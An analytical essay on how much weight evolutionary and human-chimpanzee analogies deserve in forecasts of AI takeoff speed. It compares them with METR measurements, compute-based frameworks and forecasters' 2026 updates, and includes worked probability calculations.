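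Evolutionary analogies deserve little weight in forecasts of how fast AI will progress over the next few years. They deserve somewhat more weight in estimates of how much difference abilities far beyond the human range would make.

### Why the weight should be small

Human intelligence arose once, and people still disagree about why its effects were so sudden. If a late change to the brain was responsible, AI capabilities might jump too. If evolution had only just begun to favour the relevant skills, AI should improve more smoothly, because developers have wanted useful systems all along. If the cause was culture, the speed of AI progress depends on whether AI has already gained most of the benefit by training on human text. Nobody has established which explanation is right, so the same history can support a fast takeoff, a gradual one or neither.

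Biology has examples of thresholds. Guinea pigs can have different numbers of toes because a small change in an underlying variable has a visible effect once the variable passes a certain level. But most known examples are minor changes like this one, and they provide little evidence about whether a whole mind can change in the same way.

Evolution also differs from AI development in ways that affect the main determinants of takeoff speed. When AI does AI research, it helps develop later AI systems, whereas no animal ever took over the evolution of its own species. Evolution also has no equivalent of investors who double their spending when results improve, or of rivals who copy a successful design within months.

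In 2021, forecasters had little besides analogies to go on. One participant in the debate that year complained that people were mostly trading historical comparisons, with few models of how AI progress works. Forecasters now have such models, and METR has measured the pace of progress inside a leading company. METR would not be surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. That range is wide, but the estimate at least describes the process people want to forecast.

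### What evolution can still add

We can measure only what AI has already done. AI is far better than people at chess and now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but nobody has observed a system that exceeds people at everything. The step from chimpanzees to humans is our only example of one kind of general intelligence greatly surpassing another, and it shows that a modest difference in brains can eventually produce an enormous difference in power.

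People who cite evolution as evidence often overlook that it provides no data beyond the human range either. Anyone who uses this evidence to predict superintelligence has to assume that the next step up in intelligence would matter as much as the step from chimpanzees to humans. It might matter less, because people can already use language, science and machines to do much of what chimpanzees can't do at all. The human case is therefore a good reason to take very large effects seriously, but it gives little support for expecting them by a particular date.

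Brains may be more useful as evidence about the limits of software efficiency. A software intelligence explosion has to stop at those limits, and AI's own record can't show where they are. Cotra estimates that a human brain does about 10^24 FLOP as a person grows up, while the largest training runs now use around 2 × 10^27. If training human-level AI took one such run, matching the brain's efficiency would require a 2,000-fold improvement, or about 11 doublings. That leaves room for much more progress on existing chips. The comparison is rough, because babies start with what evolution gave them, models learn far more facts than any person, and the estimate of the brain's computation could be wrong by a large factor. But forecasters would have even less idea where the limits are without it.

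### Taking evolution out of the forecasts

We can find out how much forecasters rely on evolution by removing every input based on evolution or on comparisons with brains and seeing how their forecasts change.

| Forecast | What comes from brains or evolution | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's framework | Part of the estimate of the effective FLOP gap, and the computation needed for AI that can do everything | The gap grows somewhat, and its upper limit becomes much less certain |
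| AI Futures Model | None of its main inputs | Little or nothing |
| Eth and Davidson | Nothing in the estimate of r | Nothing |
| Cunningham and colleagues | None of the three factors in their test | Nothing |

None of the forecasting methods that Lifland and colleagues list in their November update uses evolution. Eth and Davidson, and Cunningham and colleagues, also leave it out and use only data on software, AI capability and research effort. The AI Futures Model measures research taste against the differences between human researchers, but this is a comparison with people's work rather than with their brains or ancestry.

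Davidson's 2023 framework is the exception, and it draws on evolution at an important point. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* treats the FLOP gap as the framework's most important parameter, but Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy describes guesses about the gap's size as only "weakly informed by evidence".

Evolutionary estimates of the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them depend mostly on which animal one compares with humans. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* suggests that chimpanzees might be unable to do as many as 20% of cognitive tasks, even if evolution had optimised them for it. If so, crossing the gap might take only a model three times as large, matching the difference between chimpanzee and human brains, and about ten times the training compute. Even that might be more than enough, since the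 larger model would get three times the data, while people spend only one to two times as long learning as chimpanzees do. But the paper also considers the possibility that rats could manage 20%, in which case the gap in training compute would be four to six orders of magnitude instead of one.

The brain comparisons seem to shorten Davidson's estimated takeoff by months rather than years. They suggest a gap of two to three orders of magnitude, and he gives them a weight of 2 to 3. Two of his other lines of evidence, on differences between tasks and on improvement within one field, each suggest about five orders, and he gives them weights of 4 and 3. A simple weighted average is 4.3 orders with the brain comparisons and 5 without them. If effective compute grows by 1.15 orders a year, takeoff lasts 3.8 years with them and 4.3 years without them. Davidson did not combine the evidence this mechanically,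 and his reviewer objected to averaging it at all.

His estimate of the total computation AI needs is harder to replace because it builds on Cotra's biological anchors. That estimate limits the size of the gap, so without it, very long takeoffs would be harder to rule out.

Evidence from brains sometimes conflicts with evidence from AI. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates how many standard deviations AI moves up the range of human ability when effective compute increases tenfold. One standard deviation takes someone from the middle of a group to about the top sixth. In competitive programming and a mathematics competition, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the model before, and OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1. The correlation between brain size and IQ instead suggests two to six standard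 deviations for each tenfold increase.

Suppose the last part of takeoff requires AI to improve by four standard deviations. The AI data suggest a gain of one standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute, so this would take four orders of magnitude, or about three and a half years at 13.5-fold annual growth. The brain data suggest a gain of four per tenfold increase, which would reduce this to one order of magnitude and less than a year. The AI data deserve more trust because they come from AI systems, although they cover only two kinds of competition.

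The removal test shows what forecasters use, but not necessarily what they should use. People build models from quantities they can measure, and nobody can measure the chance of a threshold like the one hominids may have crossed. If forecasters leave that possibility out of a model, it gets no weight in the result, however likely it is.

### How far an uncertain analogy should move a forecast

Suppose someone thinks fast and gradual takeoffs are equally likely, then considers the human-chimpanzee argument. For the argument to be informative, changes to the brain must have caused the sudden rise of humans, and AI development must resemble evolution in the ways that matter. If they give each condition a 55% chance and treat the two as independent, they get about a 30% chance that both hold.

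If the analogy is informative, let it favour a fast takeoff by three to one. If it isn't, it favours neither side, so the ratio is one to one. The average ratio is

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6

Even odds become odds of 1.6 to 1, a probability of about 62%. If the analogy were certain to be informative, the probability would be 75%.

This method is a little generous to the analogy. It treats 30% as the chance that the analogy is informative before one learns how suddenly humans rose, and the sudden rise then makes that chance higher. But everyone who judges the analogy already knows what happened. If 30% is the judgement they reach after taking that into account, they should average the probabilities instead:

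0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 50% = 57.5%

The table varies the chance that the analogy is informative.

| Chance that the analogy is informative | Fast takeoff, averaging the ratios | Fast takeoff, averaging the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 53% |
| 30% | 62% | 58% |
| 50% | 67% | 63% |
| 80% | 72% | 70% |
| 100% | 75% | 75% |

By the stricter method, an analogy with a 30% chance of being informative can raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to at most 65%, even if an informative analogy would prove that takeoff will be fast. Finding out whether the analogy applies is therefore more useful than arguing about whether the ratio should be three to one or thirty to one.

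The analogy also changes the final probability less when better evidence is available. Suppose measurements of AI research favour a fast takeoff by four to one. Starting from even odds, the measurements alone make the probability of a fast takeoff 80%. Adding the analogy raises it to only 86%, even using the more generous method. That is a gain of six percentage points, compared with 12 when the analogy was the only evidence. All these ratios are invented, but anyone who wants to give evolution a large role has to defend a high chance that the analogy is informative, and the disagreement about causes makes that difficult.

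### What changed forecasters' minds in 2026

Christiano is a good test case because he defended gradual takeoff and argued with Yudkowsky about chimpanzees. In November 2026, he estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and METR's findings about Anthropic.

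Christiano made a similar argument in his Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety in Toronto. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that he argued AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than had been made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar surge. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more attention and investment. This analogy compares one field of AI-assisted research with another, so it needs fewer assumptions than a comparison with hominids.

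None of the nine chapter headings in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a long interview, mentions evolution. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano's main short-term worry, that automation will rapidly increase the quality and quantity of labour going into AI research. Mowshowitz adds that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. But the timing matters for the old debate about takeoff speed. World output is growing by about 3% a year, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon made output double in a year, no four-year doubling would have come first. Christiano's 2018 test would count that as a fast takeoff.

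Patel changed his mind too. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, citing the progress in mathematics, METR's report and the companies' own data. At OpenAI, for example, the 10% of researchers who used internal coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. His earlier doubts were also about AI, as he expected in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* that shortages of computing power and of data from human experts would hold it back.

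Evolution had come up in his earlier interviews. A Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo about *AI 2027* included a chapter of about seven minutes on cultural evolution and superintelligence. By November 2026, measurements of AI research had become the main subject.

Davidson's change of view shows this most clearly, because his 2023 framework did use chimpanzee brains. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three links:

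1. More capable AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort.
3. More research effort makes AI more capable.

He now thinks AI provides much more labour at each level of capability than he had expected. He has only slightly raised his estimate of how much that labour increases total effort. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps. But scarce compute could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace. He also thinks research effort improves AI a bit more than he had believed. Someone who doubts that AI caused the recent speedup should raise this estimate by more, since the same effort must then have produced more progress, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew much faster.

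Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is far from inevitable. His argument doesn't rely on evidence from brains or evolution, so someone who rejected his earlier comparison with chimpanzees could still accept every step of it.

The AI Futures Project was already adjusting its forecasts in a similar way before METR's report. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. That range does not account for slower growth in compute and staff. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) also cites signs that OpenAI and Anthropic are close to AI that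 improves itself.

Sceptics mostly argue about the same evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR has close ties to the industry, that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, and that the report came out shortly before Anthropic went public. Naam uses estimates of research productivity and the resources companies spend to argue that the feedback loop is too weak. Biology can also support the view that AI has a long way to go. Erdil, who sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, has used a comparison with animals. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu, has a chapter headed "Even reasoning models lack animal intelligence".

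These changes of mind reveal only a limited amount about the influence of evolutionary analogies. The evidence from fossils and chimpanzees was the same in 2026 as in 2021, so it could hardly have caused anyone to change their forecast, but it may have shaped people's initial views. Someone who had long believed in thresholds might have needed less evidence from METR to expect a fast takeoff, and might have mentioned only the new evidence when explaining the change.

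Forecasts that use only AI data have also been wrong. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd, who extrapolated existing trends. Mowshowitz complains that many people who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because the companies had already described the same acceleration. These errors are a reason to keep a wide range of forecasts, but they don't strengthen the evolutionary evidence, which gives no dates that anyone could have checked.

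### Economic growth and past technologies as alternatives

Forecasters who want a historical comparison have two other options. One is the acceleration of economic growth over the last 10,000 years, in which population growth and new ideas reinforced each other. This resembles the feedback loop in AI research much more closely than hominid evolution does. The acceleration had at least two major episodes, farming and industry, but the earlier figures are close to guesswork. Forecasters can use this history as evidence that growth sometimes shifts to a much faster rate, but not to estimate whether such a shift would take months or decades with AI.

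The record of past technologies is better evidence than evolution about jumps in progress, because people deliberately made those technologies more useful, as AI developers do with AI. AI Impacts found ten very large jumps in its survey of nearly forty trends. Suppose someone initially considers every frequency of jumps from 0 to 100% equally likely. If they then count human intelligence as one case, and as a jump, they can be 95% confident that the frequency is between 16% and 99%. Ten jumps in forty cases would narrow that range to about 14–40%.

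The real frequency of jumps is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. Even so, forty imperfect cases are much more informative than one case that people can't agree how to classify. Their main weakness is that technologies like steamships and telegraph cables didn't design their successors, so we can't use them to estimate how fast progress could become once AI does the research.

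Past technologies deserve more weight than evolution in estimating the chance of a sudden jump. Economic growth deserves more weight than evolution in estimating the chance of sustained acceleration, and measurements of AI research deserve more weight than either. Evolution is the best historical comparison only for estimating how much power a more capable kind of mind could gain over a less capable one.
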